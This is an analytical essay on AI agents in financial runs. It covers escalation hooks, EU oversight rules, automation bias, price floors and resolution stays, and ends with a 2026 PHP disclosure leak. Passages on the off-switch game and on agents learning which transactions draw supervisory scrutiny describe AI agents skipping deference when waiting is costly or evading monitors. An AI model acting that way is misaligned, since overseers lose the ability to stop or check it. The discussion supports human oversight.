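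The bank also has to define what the agent does while it waits. If the agent does nothing, a loan repayable on demand stays in place, but an overnight loan is repaid the next morning, so the hook must tell the agent to renew it for another day. The agent should keep making routine payments, since a missed one could cause alarm. It should not protect the bank in other ways that hurt the borrower just as much, such as selling the borrower's bonds.

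The call should go to someone who can make commitments for the bank and change the agent's instructions, with a deputy for nights and holidays. That person needs to see how much money has already gone out, what the agent would do next, the figures it relied on and what an hour's delay might cost. The agent's explanation cannot replace the figures. The treasurer would also want to know what the other lenders are doing, and an official may be the only person who can tell them.

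If nobody answers, the agent can either carry on or stay stopped. An agent that resumed after 30 minutes would finish at 10.50, giving officials only an extra half hour. One that waited indefinitely could cost its bank up to $900 million because someone missed a call. As a compromise, the agent could resume slowly. At 1 per cent every ten minutes, it would take 15 hours to withdraw the remaining 90 per cent.

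Finally, officials must be able to reach the same person. The bank could give its supervisor the on-call number, and the hook could alert the supervisor and the treasurer together. A single alert might mean little, but if six banks' agents stopped lending to the same borrower within five minutes, officials would know that a run had probably begun. Supervisors had no such early warning of the run on Silicon Valley Bank.

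### How many lenders need a hook?

One bank's hook does little for a borrower with many lenders. The firm in the earlier example owes 10 to each of ten lenders. It can pay everyone in full if lenders withdraw no more than 17.5 of the 100 early, because at that point its remaining assets would bring in 82.5, exactly what it would still owe. Suppose all ten lenders' agents start to withdraw, and only those with hooks stop at a set percentage while the rest take everything. The table shows how much leaves before any of the lenders with hooks has made a decision.

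| Hook stops the agent at | All ten lenders have hooks | Nine have hooks | Eight have hooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 14.5 | 24 |
| 10% | 10 | 19 | 28 |
| 20% | 20 | 28 | 36 |

A hook at 10 per cent keeps the firm solvent only if every lender has one. At 5 per cent, the firm can survive one lender without a hook but not two. A bank looking only at its own loan might think 20 per cent was cautious, but ten hooks at that level would leave the firm slightly insolvent. An authority would therefore have to set the threshold, or at least know what the banks had chosen.

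Hooks are much less useful when the agents work for ordinary depositors. Each agent would hand the decision back to its depositor, and officials cannot call thousands of depositors. The hook might make things worse, because each depositor would receive a message that their agent had flagged the bank as being in trouble.

### Seventeen hours of attention

Someone has to deal with every alert. If 50 firms each send an authority four alerts a day, and an official spends five minutes on each alert, the work takes almost 17 hours a day. Three officials could manage that on a normal day. But the authority would receive about 50,000 alerts a year, and nearly all would be false alarms.

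In a real run the alerts would arrive together. If all 50 firms' agents stopped at once, one official making five-minute calls would take more than four hours to get through them, while ten officials would need 25 minutes. Each firm would spend only 20 minutes a day on alerts, so it would mainly be the authority that was short of time. It could save time by calling only when several firms' agents stopped over the same borrower, but it would then miss trouble that began at a single large lender.

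### What European rules already require

Trading firms in the European Union have had to follow similar rules since 2018. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers investment firms that trade by algorithm, and several of its requirements address failures like those at Knight:

- **Kill function.** A firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its orders that have not yet gone through.
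- **Automatic shut-off.** After a strategy has run a set number of times, the trading system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
- **Monitoring.** The trader in charge and an independent risk control team must both watch the trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem.
- **Overrides.** If a control blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, risk managers must check it and a designated person must authorise it. This is only for specific trades in exceptional circumstances.
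- **Contact.** The regulator and the exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times. The firm must test its contact channels periodically, including the arrangements for out of hours.

The automatic shut-off is already a kind of escalation hook, and the contact rule gives officials a person to call. At Knight's rate of loss, an alert after five seconds would have come before the firm had lost $1 million, but someone would still have had to read it. A firm must also be able to shut down a program without disrupting the market. This is hard because, as Brunnermeier warns, a sudden stop can leave hedges half finished.

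These rules apply to orders that firms send to trading venues. They would cover the treasury agent if it sold government bonds on an exchange, but not if it withdrew a deposit or let a loan lapse. The kill function also cannot reverse a completed trade.

In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explains how the rules apply to newer systems. It advises that the rules still apply when a trader approves each order, if a program chose the price, timing or quantity. It suggests that firms consider new tests after they retrain a machine-learning component. A firm that uses a supplier's algorithm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. According to a law firm's summary, Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* (2026), ESMA also expects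 firms to consider the particular risks of generative AI and other advanced methods when they design their controls.

The EU's AI Act has a more general rule on human oversight in *Article 14*. The current text, published by the European Commission, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to let people monitor a system, override its output and stop it safely with a button or something similar. Developers must also enable the people in charge to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system recommends.

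Article 14 does not apply yet, because an amendment delayed the duties for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes the amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Under *Article 113* of the Act, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, confirms the delay to 2027 and 2028.

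Even then, the rule will probably not apply to the treasury agent. According to ESMA, AI-based trading is not currently a high-risk use, though the EU reviews the list of such uses every year. The financial uses that the law firm William Fry identifies as potentially high-risk involve individual people, such as assessing someone's creditworthiness. An AI system that withdraws €500 million from another bank may therefore not need a stop button, even though one that helps a bank refuse someone a €500 loan might.

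### Would the person on call really decide?

Brunnermeier discusses requiring a person to authorise AI actions above a set size, so that someone is liable for them. In his view, a high threshold may let the agent act unchecked when it matters most, while a low one produces so many requests that people start approving everything. With four alerts a day, a treasurer would approve about 1,000 a year, and might well spend only the same few seconds on the one that mattered as on the others.

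People already click through warnings in finance. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. A pop-up showed warnings, but the trader could dismiss it without scrolling down to read them all. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority later found that Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The sales contributed to a brief crash in Nordic share prices.

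ESMA and national regulators followed up on that crash in 2024 by reviewing firms' controls. They found that most firms had controls, but that practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA now distinguishes two kinds of block. A soft block warns the trader, who can continue, preferably only after a deliberate step such as re-entering the order. A hard block stops the order, and the trader cannot lift it alone or get round it by splitting the order. By this standard, an escalation hook should be a hard block, and any decision to lift it should involve a second person.

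Experiments in medicine suggest that experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of scans correctly. When they were wrong, the least experienced group got about 20 per cent right and the most experienced about 45 per cent. The radiologists could check each suggestion against the scan, whereas a treasurer in a hurry might have only the figures the agent had selected.

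*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They tended to do better together where the people had been more accurate than the AI, and worse where the AI had been more accurate. A treasurer is therefore unlikely to improve on a capable agent's reading of a borrower's accounts, but may know more than the agent about whether the borrower's owners will put in money, or what an official has just said.

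In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for focusing on the companies that provide AI, because this does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. In the treasury example, the bank, not the model's supplier, controls how many alerts a person receives, how long they have and whether anyone blames them for a delay.

Brunnermeier's deeper objection is that people cannot usefully authorise what they do not understand. If an agent's action cannot be explained, the person approves it blindly, and the firm has someone to hold liable but no more control. He also suggests that supervisors should always have a more capable model than the firms they oversee. A bank could similarly use a second model to check the first, but the treasurer would then have to decide whether to trust the second.

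The objection is strongest when the person's job is to find a mistake in the agent's reasoning, and matters less when an official is asking lenders to wait. The agent may be right that the borrower is weak and that its bank would be safer withdrawing its money. The treasurer then has to decide whether the bank will keep lending if the others do. Bankers made that decision about Korea in 1997 without having to interpret an AI's reasoning. A trigger based on the amount withdrawn also works whether or not anyone understands why the agent is withdrawing it.

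### The cost of waiting while others leave

Danielsson and Uthemann expect competitive pressure to push people out of big decisions, and the same pressure would work against hooks. In the ten-lender example, if nine lenders have hooks at 10 per cent and the tenth has none, the tenth gets all its money out and the firm can no longer fully repay the rest. The nine would each lose only about 1 per cent of their loan if they all stayed, but each would know that the firm was now insolvent and that another departure would make things worse.

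This is a good reason to doubt that firms will install hooks voluntarily, but a weaker argument against a rule that applies to all of them. European trading firms compete on speed, yet all of them have to run every order through their controls. A common rule would also give agents less reason to rush. If every agent must stop at 10 per cent, none has reason to expect the others to withdraw everything within 20 minutes. All of them might still withdraw the first 10 per cent, as the table assumes, but the firm would survive that.

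Such a rule would be hard to extend to every lender. In 1997, a hook that covered only European banks would not have stopped American and Japanese lenders from pulling their money out of Korea. Hedge funds and companies, which have no bank supervisor, also lend in these markets. A hook also holds the money only until a person releases it, so if ten treasurers had all approved the withdrawal at 10.03, it would have delayed the run by only a minute.

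### Could an authority's software make the request?

Danielsson and Uthemann propose a direct link between an authority's AI and the AI of the firms it supervises. The authority's system could query each firm's AI on how it would react to a fall in prices or a change in policy, without seeing the firm's underlying data. Officials could combine the answers to estimate how much stress would make many firms sell together, and to test which intervention would prevent that selling. They call such a link technically straightforward in their later article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025).

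They describe using the link to check compliance, compare firms' systems with regulatory standards, and simulate a crisis. They do not propose using it to ask agents to hold back, but it could carry such a request. Suppose all ten lenders' agents have just stopped at their hooks. Through its system, the authority asks each agent how many of the others would have to stay for it to leave its money in place until 5 p.m. Each answers eight, within limits its bank has set. The system can then tell all ten that their conditions hold. The arrangement survives one refusal, because each of the remaining nine agents still has eight others with it, but it fails if two refuse, because each remaining agent then has only seven.

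William Rhodes needed a weekend to collect promises of this kind from Korea's lenders. Software could collect them in seconds while the hooks held the money. Each agent would then have good evidence about what nearly all the others would do, which the self-interested agent in the earlier example lacked. The evidence would be even stronger if each bank's payment system locked the money until the agreed time, so that an agent could not promise to stay and then leave.

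The link would also create new risks. A question can reveal as much as an announcement. If the authority's system asked 50 agents what they would do if a certain bank lost a tenth of its deposits, all 50 would have reason to suspect that the bank was in trouble. The authority could hide the real question by asking about many banks every day, even in quiet times. But Brunnermeier warns that firms' AI may learn which transactions attract scrutiny and which tests are predictable, and regular questions would give it more to learn from. An attacker who took over the link could also send forged requests to every agent at once.

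The banks would need to know who bears the loss if waiting leads to one. If the treasury agent agrees to wait until 5 p.m. and the borrower fails at 3, its bank may lose much of the $900 million. In 1997 bankers could question the officials, bargain over the terms and refuse. A bank might not feel able to refuse a message from its supervisor's computer, and the request would then be close to an order but lack an order's legal safeguards. A board would have good reason to let the agent agree only to a short wait, perhaps 30 minutes, while the treasurer and the officials spoke.

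## Can commitments made in advance replace persuasion?

Officials have to ask firms to hold back when nothing else obliges the firms to do so. If the authority or the firms had committed to a response in advance, an agent could take it into account as soon as trouble began, and officials wouldn't need to contact the firms. An authority can promise support that makes leaving pointless, and firms can promise not to leave.

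### A price floor that nobody uses

Central banks operate standing facilities, which offer to lend or buy on published terms without a new decision each time. But in a crisis, they usually prefer to decide case by case. Danielsson and Uthemann expect this to be too slow once AI agents are involved, so they propose facilities that start automatically when a market indicator crosses a preset threshold. Danielsson suggests that these could release cash while firms' AI is still evaluating whether to join a run.

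Such a promise can work before any money changes hands. Suppose an asset trades at 100. An agent can borrow units, sell them, and buy them back later at a lower price. Borrowing and trading cost it 11 a unit, so it profits only if the price falls below 89. One agent can't push the price that low alone, but if many sell together, the price might reach 70 and each would make 19 a unit. Each agent therefore has a reason to sell if it expects the others to.

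Now suppose an authority promises to buy any amount at 90. The agent can then gain at most 10 a unit from the fall, but the bet still costs 11, so the agent would lose 1 a unit even if every other agent joined in. If the agents believe the promise, none makes the bet and the authority buys nothing.

In *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability*, Danielsson and Uthemann compare advance commitments with the setting of short-term interest rates. When a central bank announces a rate, the market moves to it without the bank having to act, because traders know the bank can and will intervene.

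A facility can also lower the threshold in the model of runs. If it refunded two-fifths of what investors lost by staying through a crisis, the threshold of 0.5 in the earlier example would fall to 0.375. If it refunded the whole loss, nobody would gain by leaving.

The best-known real case is from the euro-area debt crisis. In July 2012 Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and in September the bank set out a programme for buying the bonds of governments in trouble. Spain's ten-year borrowing cost fell from over 7.5 per cent in late July to less than 5.5 per cent at the end of the year. More than a decade later, the bank had bought nothing under the programme. This shows how much a believed promise can achieve. But the programme was not automatic, since the bank took weeks to design it, attached conditions, and kept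 the right to decide whether to buy.

### What if the asset is worth less than the floor?

If the asset in the example is worth $80, everyone who sells it to the authority at $90 gains $10 a unit at the public's expense. On 500 million units, the authority would pay $45 billion for assets worth $40 billion.

If the asset is worth 100 and sellers are only panicking, the authority makes 10 a unit instead. Suppose it thinks a panic is three times as likely as a real loss of value. If people sold the same amount in both cases, the authority would make an average of 5 a unit. But agents that can tell the two cases apart would sell to the authority only when the asset was worth 80, so it would lose 10 on every unit it bought. A mistaken floor therefore costs the authority more when agents are better informed.

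The authority could limit its purchases, but then holders would rush to sell before it reached the limit. Something similar happened to Britain, which had promised to keep the pound above a fixed rate against the German mark. On 16 September 1992, traders sold so many pounds that the government spent billions from its reserves and abandoned the promise that evening. The Treasury later estimated the cost at about £3.3 billion.

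Danielsson and Uthemann suggest protecting the central bank with collateral requirements and haircuts set in advance. A haircut is the difference between an asset's value and the amount the central bank will lend against it. With a 25 per cent haircut, the firm with ten lenders could borrow up to 82.5 against its assets of 110, enough to pay eight of them immediately. The other two could wait safely, because the firm would not have had to sell anything cheaply.

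But suppose the assets appeared to be worth 110 and were really worth 70. The central bank would recover 70 of the 80 it had lent, and the last two lenders would get nothing. Public money would have helped the other eight get their money out. A person might have noticed the problem and refused to lend, though probably not in time in a fast crisis.

Danielsson and Uthemann add that the facilities might have to cover firms other than banks that are large enough in important markets. The Bank of England took a step in this direction in 2025 by opening a facility that can lend to insurers and pension funds during severe trouble in the government bond market, though the Bank still decides when to activate it.

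An automatic lending facility may also discourage firms from helping one another. The fourteen firms that rescued LTCM would have had less reason to pay if the fund could have borrowed from the Fed automatically. Danielsson and Uthemann reply that a facility which prevents runs will seldom have to lend, so it should not encourage much recklessness, though they accept that a badly designed one would.

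They also describe a facility in which the central bank's own AI would test interventions through the direct link to firms' AI, then carry out the best one, either automatically or under a person's supervision. This might cope better with a crisis that no threshold was designed for. But the price floor works because every agent knows what the authority will do. Agents could only guess what the central bank's AI would choose, so the facility would be closer to discretion exercised at machine speed than to a commitment.

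### A promise not to end the contract

Firms in the derivatives market have already made one large commitment to hold back. Derivatives contracts usually let one party end them early if the other gets into serious trouble. Lehman had more than 900,000 of these contracts when it failed, and many of its trading partners quickly ended theirs. *A Step Closer to Ending Too Big to Fail* (2015) calls limiting such rights a key challenge in planning for a large bank's failure. Some contracts let a firm leave when only an affiliate of its trading partner has failed, so trouble at a parent company can harm a healthy subsidiary.

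Many countries now have a process called resolution, in which an authority takes control of a failing bank and sells or refinances it. Their laws often include a stay, which temporarily prevents the bank's trading partners from ending contracts on the grounds that it has entered resolution. But ISDA (2015), the derivatives industry's trade association, explained that it was uncertain whether one country's stay would bind a contract under another country's law.

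ISDA worked with the Financial Stability Board on a standard text, called a protocol, in which firms agree to respect these stays across borders. Eighteen large banks signed in November 2014. ISDA (2014) expected this to extend the stays to more than 90 per cent of the banks' derivatives by face value. The banks were now bound by contract to hold back, so officials no longer had to rely on them to do so when asked.

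Investment funds were harder to recruit. JD Supra's *Orderly Unwinding* points out that they had to consider their duties to their own investors before voluntarily giving up a valuable right. Regulators therefore put pressure on the banks. Markets Media's *ISDA Launches Resolution Stay Jurisdictional Modular Protocol* (2016) reports that various countries were starting to require certain banks to obtain their trading partners' consent to the stays.

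The American rule is particularly strong. If one of the largest banks makes any new contract of this kind with a customer, it must also bring its older ones with that customer's whole group into line (ISDA, 2019). A fund that refuses the terms cannot keep doing this business with the bank. ISDA listed 400 parties to the 2015 protocol in November 2024 and 33,013 parties to the later American one in November 2026. Persuasion was enough to bring in the largest banks, but most of their customers joined because of regulation.

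The stays last only until the end of the next business day in the United States, and up to two business days elsewhere. If the authority finds a sound owner for the bank or refinances it in that time, the stay can become permanent. Otherwise, trading partners regain their right to end their contracts. By contrast, Morrison Foerster's *Navigating Contracts with FDIC Receiverships and Bridge Banks* describes a 90-day bar on ending a failed American bank's contracts in general.

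Regulators used a stay when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. According to JD Supra's *Silicon Valley Bank Receivership FAQ*, the bank's trading partners could not end their derivatives contracts because of the failure for one business day. After that, they could not end them on those grounds at all, because the contracts had moved to a new bank that regulators had set up. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) noted that they could still end the contracts for other reasons, such as a missed payment. American law imposed this stay, so it did not test the promises in the protocols.

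Those promises might have been tested a week later, when Credit Suisse was close to failure. It was one of the original eighteen signatories, and the Swiss authorities had a plan for its resolution. Despite the years spent preparing the commitment, officials went back to persuasion and spent a weekend arranging the bank's sale to UBS, another of the eighteen, with public guarantees. Because Credit Suisse never entered resolution, the stay never took effect.

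The sale also shows how narrow the commitment is. A stay begins only after an authority takes legal control of a bank. It does not stop anyone from refusing to renew a loan the day before, when persuasion would be most useful, and it would not have applied to a hedge fund like LTCM.

### Could an agent carry a similar term?

A loan contract could limit how fast an agent may withdraw money once someone has declared a period of stress. Suppose all ten lenders agree to withdraw no more than 1 per cent of their original loans per hour. If the limit applied from the start, their agents would take 17.5 hours to withdraw 17.5 per cent of the total lent, which is the most the firm can lose early and still repay everyone, so officials would have a night to work in.

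But the limit helps only if the declaration comes quickly. If all ten agents emptied their loans in 20 minutes, as the treasury agent did, the firm would pass that point in three and a half minutes.

A supervisor would struggle to notice the run, check it and declare stress in so short a time. The borrower would know sooner but would have reason to delay, because a declaration would reveal that it was in trouble. A formula could trigger the declaration immediately, for example when total withdrawals reached 5 per cent in ten minutes. But agents would then have a reason to withdraw before the published threshold was reached, as investors in money market funds did in March 2020. Resolution stays largely avoid disputes about timing because they start with a public legal act, but that act comes too late for this purpose.

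The contract could instead apply the limit all the time, so no declaration would be needed. Each lender would in effect have to give notice before leaving. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, many more banks and firms survived when agents that signed an agreement had to give a round's notice. Real lenders would want a higher interest rate because they could no longer get all their money back on demand. They would also need exceptions for wages and other urgent payments.

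Such a term might spread the way the protocols did. A few large banks could adopt it first, and regulators could then require those banks to include it in their contracts with everyone else. A lender that doesn't need to deal with those banks could still refuse.

### Writing the public interest into the agent

A contract can cover only the actions its drafters thought of. An agent might keep its loan in place, as agreed, but sell the borrower's bonds. Breeden has asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy aims, so that they would avoid such harm without a specific rule. She raised this as a question to explore in simulations and did not propose a design.

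One simple version would make the agent count other lenders' losses alongside its own, but at a reduced weight. In the ten-lender example, suppose an agent expects four others to leave. It gets 7.9 if it stays and 10 if it leaves, a gain of 2.1 from leaving. But its departure forces another cheap sale, which costs the remaining five lenders a total of 7.9. The agent would stay if it gave their losses just over a quarter of the weight of its own. If it expected six others to leave, it would need a weight of just over a half.

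The same weight on others' losses would not make the agent stay with a firm that is simply insolvent. If the assets are worth 70 whatever happens, a lender that leaves first gains 3 and the others lose 3, so an agent that gives others' losses less than full weight would leave. A moderate weight could therefore prevent a wasteful run without requiring a bank to give up money merely so that others lose less.

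An agent would seldom know these figures and would have to estimate other firms' losses from incomplete information. A bank could also quietly set the weight to zero. Training might also fail to teach the intended aim. Brunnermeier gives the example of a trading system trained on decades of falling interest rates. It might learn just to hold long-term bonds, because that had always served its real objective, and keep holding them after rates began to rise. An agent trained in calm years to stay with borrowers might likewise learn only that staying is usually profitable.

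Brunnermeier's alternative, an agent that treats its objective as incomplete, draws on *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), which studied when a machine would let a person switch it off. Suppose an agent considering a withdrawal thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that people really want it, which would make it worth 4, and a 30 per cent chance that it is a mistake, which would make it worth −6.

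| What the agent does | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws without asking | 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 | 1.0 |
| Does nothing | | 0 |
| Asks a person who knows the right answer | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 | 2.8 |

Asking is the agent's best option because the person will block the withdrawal if it is a mistake. The agent doesn't need to be told to defer, since deferring serves its own objective. It would still ask even if the person was sometimes wrong, as long as that was less than about 39 per cent of the time.

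The result depends on the agent's doubt, since an agent certain that withdrawing was right would gain nothing by asking. It also depends on how much the agent would lose by waiting for an answer. In this example, asking is worth 1.8 more than acting alone, so the agent will go ahead without asking if it would lose more than that by waiting. Waiting leads to large losses in a run, so this kind of deference may be weakest when officials most need it.

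What the agent learns about the people it defers to also matters. If it inferred the central bank's preferences from past behaviour, it would find, as Brunnermeier observes, that central banks stepped in with support in 2008 and 2023. It might conclude that the central bank likes to rescue markets, and therefore take more risk.

### Rules or discretion?

An authority that promises to let reckless firms fail will often rescue them when the time comes, because the immediate damage from a failure looks worse than the risk of encouraging more recklessness. A binding rule makes the promise easier to believe, but it also leaves officials less free to respond to situations that nobody foresaw when the rule was written.

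Brunnermeier says central banks have relied on increasingly detailed rules since about 2000. He thinks this would be a losing strategy against agents that understand the central bank better than it understands them, because each extra detail gives them something to exploit. Danielsson and Uthemann give the example of the leverage ratio, which limits how much a bank can borrow relative to its capital. A bank could use AI to find economically equivalent forms of borrowing that the ratio treats differently, perhaps through derivatives.

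Brunnermeier therefore recommends rules that are blunt, making few distinctions, and strict, allowing few exceptions. A blunt rule for the firm with ten lenders might limit its debts to 70, the amount it could raise in a hurried sale. The firm could then repay every lender even in a run, so none would need to hurry. The regulator would not have to understand the lenders' agents. But the firm's owners would have to provide 40 instead of 10 of its 110 in assets, and so would the owners of a similar firm whose lenders were unlikely to run. Brunnermeier calls such rules a retreat and admits that they burden good and bad risks alike.

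Work by the economist Gabriel Carroll gives some support to blunt financial rules, but only by analogy, because his result is about pay. In his model, an employer does not know everything a worker might do and wants protection against the worst case. The best contract is a simple one that pays the worker a fixed share of the output.

A simple promise of support can also make the system more fragile. Suppose lenders fear that an asset priced at 100 could fall to 70. They will lend an investor 70 to buy it, and the investor must put in 30. If they believe in a price floor at 90, they can safely lend 90 per unit, and the same 30 buys three units instead of one. If the authority later withdrew the floor, a 10 per cent fall would wipe out the investor, so the authority might feel unable to withdraw it. Brunnermeier calls a related trap financial dominance, in which a central bank must cut interest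 rates, or avoid raising them, to prevent a financial crisis. A price floor is therefore much safer alongside a limit on borrowing.

Constructive ambiguity was meant to discourage this kind of risk-taking, because a firm that can't count on support has a reason to be careful. Brunnermeier expects AI to end this ambiguity, because agents will work out any rule that officials follow but do not announce. He notes that models already analyse the Fed chair's facial expressions. People without such tools would still have to guess, so vagueness would mainly put them at a disadvantage.

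Danielsson and Uthemann point out that officials do not know how they will react until they see the circumstances. An agent therefore cannot uncover their decision beforehand. It may still learn that central banks usually help when much of the system is in danger, and that could be enough to bet on. Ambiguity about whether an authority will save a particular firm may therefore last longer than ambiguity about whether it will save the market.

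Brunnermeier considers genuine randomness within announced limits the only robust form of ambiguity. Suppose the authority picks the price floor at random between 86 and 94, with every value equally likely. Agents no longer know how far they must push the price before the authority buys. But the bet that pays only below 89, which always lost money against a fixed floor of 90, now succeeds three times in eight. It still loses 1 on average, but a desperate or reckless firm might take it. The promise now reliably rules out only bets that need a price below 86. Randomness therefore seems better suited to inspections, or to the timing of an intervention, than to a promise meant to calm people. A central bank would also find it hard to tell a parliament that a random draw had decided how much support a market received.

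In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, University of Chicago economist Raghuram Rajan was not convinced that policy should change yet. He asked whether the contest would be between people and AI, or between people who all have AI to help them. He also questioned whether people are any easier to explain than AI. Capital, collateral and margin requirements already protect the financial system against behaviour that cannot be explained. These tools are also fairly blunt, so he and Brunnermeier may disagree less about the kind of protection than about how urgently authorities need more of it.

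Rajan also doubted that agents would all act alike. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly, and got three quite different verses. This is weak evidence about how agents would act in a bank run, where the only choices may be to stay or leave, but it is consistent with the large differences between models in Fu and colleagues' games.

The strongest evidence for discretion comes from actual crises. Barclays could not buy Lehman in time because nobody would set aside the requirement for a shareholder vote. With Credit Suisse, the authorities abandoned their prepared plan because they judged a sale safer. A strict rule would have prevented that, though people still dispute whether the sale was the right choice. But discretion takes time. Both decisions took a weekend, and agents might not leave officials that long.

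Authorities could use a rule for the first few hours and discretion after that, as they do with resolution stays. A facility might lend automatically until the next morning, at a large haircut, while officials called the lenders and examined the borrower's books. But if the support might end at 9 a.m., every agent would have a reason to leave just before then. Short renewals of bank loans to Korea in 1997 created the same problem, until the banks agreed on a longer extension in early January 1998.

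## Does the same problem arise in cyber incidents and among AI developers?

Firms outside finance also sometimes need to hold back together. Companies that find a dangerous flaw in widely used software have to keep it secret until someone has written a fix. AI developers may want to slow down but fear losing ground to rivals that don't. Events in 2026 tested both kinds of restraint.

### Keeping a flaw secret

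In coordinated disclosure, people who find a flaw report it privately to whoever maintains the software, and both sides keep the details secret until an agreed date for publishing a fix. This period of secrecy is called an embargo.

The date matters because a fix also helps attackers. Anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out how to attack computers that still run the old version. If everyone learns of the fix at the same moment, attackers at least get no head start on users.

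An embargo usually depends on trust. PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) notes that the advisory form on GitHub, a site where many projects keep their code, has no field for an embargo date, so those involved must agree on the timing themselves. An embargo resembles a standstill among creditors but is more fragile, because a single leak can end it, while the firm with ten lenders could still repay everyone if one lender left early.

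### The PHP emergency

PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). In October 2026 its maintainers had to release an emergency fix for two critical flaws. The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the work on the language, described the release the same day in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

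PHP limits how much memory each request to a website may use. If a request reached the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this to run commands on the server without logging in. A developer found the first signs of the problem in 2024, but nobody knew then how to exploit it. The security team considered several fixes, but all had drawbacks, and the team could not reach the consensus it required. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure", and the team is changing its process so that a majority can decide.

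AI tools then turned the suspicion into a working attack. The security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 under an OpenAI programme, and on 11 August it reported a way to take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The security firm Wiz reported a further route on 24 August.

A small group from OpenAI, Calif, Wiz and the PHP project coordinated the response, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026). They planned to release the fix on Thursday 22 October, but the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online that Tuesday. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes several leaks that day, including a deleted forum post that survived in screenshots. The security firm watchTowr also publicly confirmed that the flaws were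 real, while acknowledging that everyone was supposed to wait until Thursday.

Calif then accidentally published a video of the attack. Early on Wednesday Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the fix in advance, released it to its own customers more than six hours before everyone else could get it. Attackers could study the fix while other users waited. Chainguard's chief executive disputed the Foundation's account but not the timing. The company had protected its own customers first, much as a lender protects itself by withdrawing before others.

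The maintainers brought the release forward to Wednesday. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) records that a developer sent out the changes at 6.30 a.m. after four hours' sleep.

Few people had reliable facts in the meantime. The most repeated advice was to switch off one setting, but Daubois explains that this helped only with the flaw that had caused less alarm. None of the articles he had read mentioned the stopgap that PHP's own advisory put first for the other flaw.

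Cybersecurity agencies in several countries advised organisations that could not update immediately to consider taking their systems offline. The British government went further and ordered dozens of its own websites offline, according to *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (McElroy, 2026). The Wikimedia Foundation shut down several systems until it could update them safely, so some readers briefly lost access to parts of Wikipedia, according to the Taiwanese news report *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取* (阿利恩 Alion, 2026). Some BBC programme pages also went down. McElroy describes the BBC as joining the rush to protect its services, but *PHP2Shell漏洞風暴 BBC多個節目網頁暫時下線* (阿利恩 Alion, 2026) notes that the BBC had not yet confirmed the reason.

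These owners were in effect using a kill switch on their own sites, and they could do so without consulting anyone. Unlike a lender that withdraws during a bank run and leaves less for the others, a website owner who updates or goes offline does not harm other owners. Once the fix was out, officials could therefore urge everyone to act at once.

### Did AI shorten the time between a fix and an attack?

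One of Amazon's decoy servers, which imitate vulnerable machines, recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, three days before the leak. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws, or whether the attempt would have worked. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reports that new attack code appeared within hours of the release. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, counted tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes and millions by that night.

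Successful attacks took longer. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that a researcher had recorded 35 successes by 26 October on decoy servers deliberately set up to favour the attacker. GreyNoise monitors attacks with its own sensors, and its log, *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), shows more than 200,000 attempts by 28 October but only two successes, both on that day.

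| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Start of Calif's audit to its report of a working attack | 12 days |
| That report to the final version of the main fix | 68 days |
| Leak to release | About 23 hours |
| Release to new attack code | Hours |
| Release to the first success on GreyNoise's sensors | More than six days |

The fourth row has a precedent from before modern AI. In October 2014 the maintainers of Drupal, a program for running websites, published a fix for a serious flaw. They later told owners to assume that attackers had broken into any site not updated within seven hours. Because attackers moved that quickly without modern AI, the events of 2026 don't establish that AI has shortened the time between a fix and an attack.

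AI's effect is clearer before the fix is released. For two years nobody found a way to exploit the memory problem, and then two teams reported one on the same day. An attacker with similar tools might have found one at any point in the following ten weeks, which makes a long embargo riskier. But the maintainers needed most of that time, because the fix changed 390 files. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a small group of volunteers and contractors does this work, and that one of them reads each report before the team reaches a verdict.

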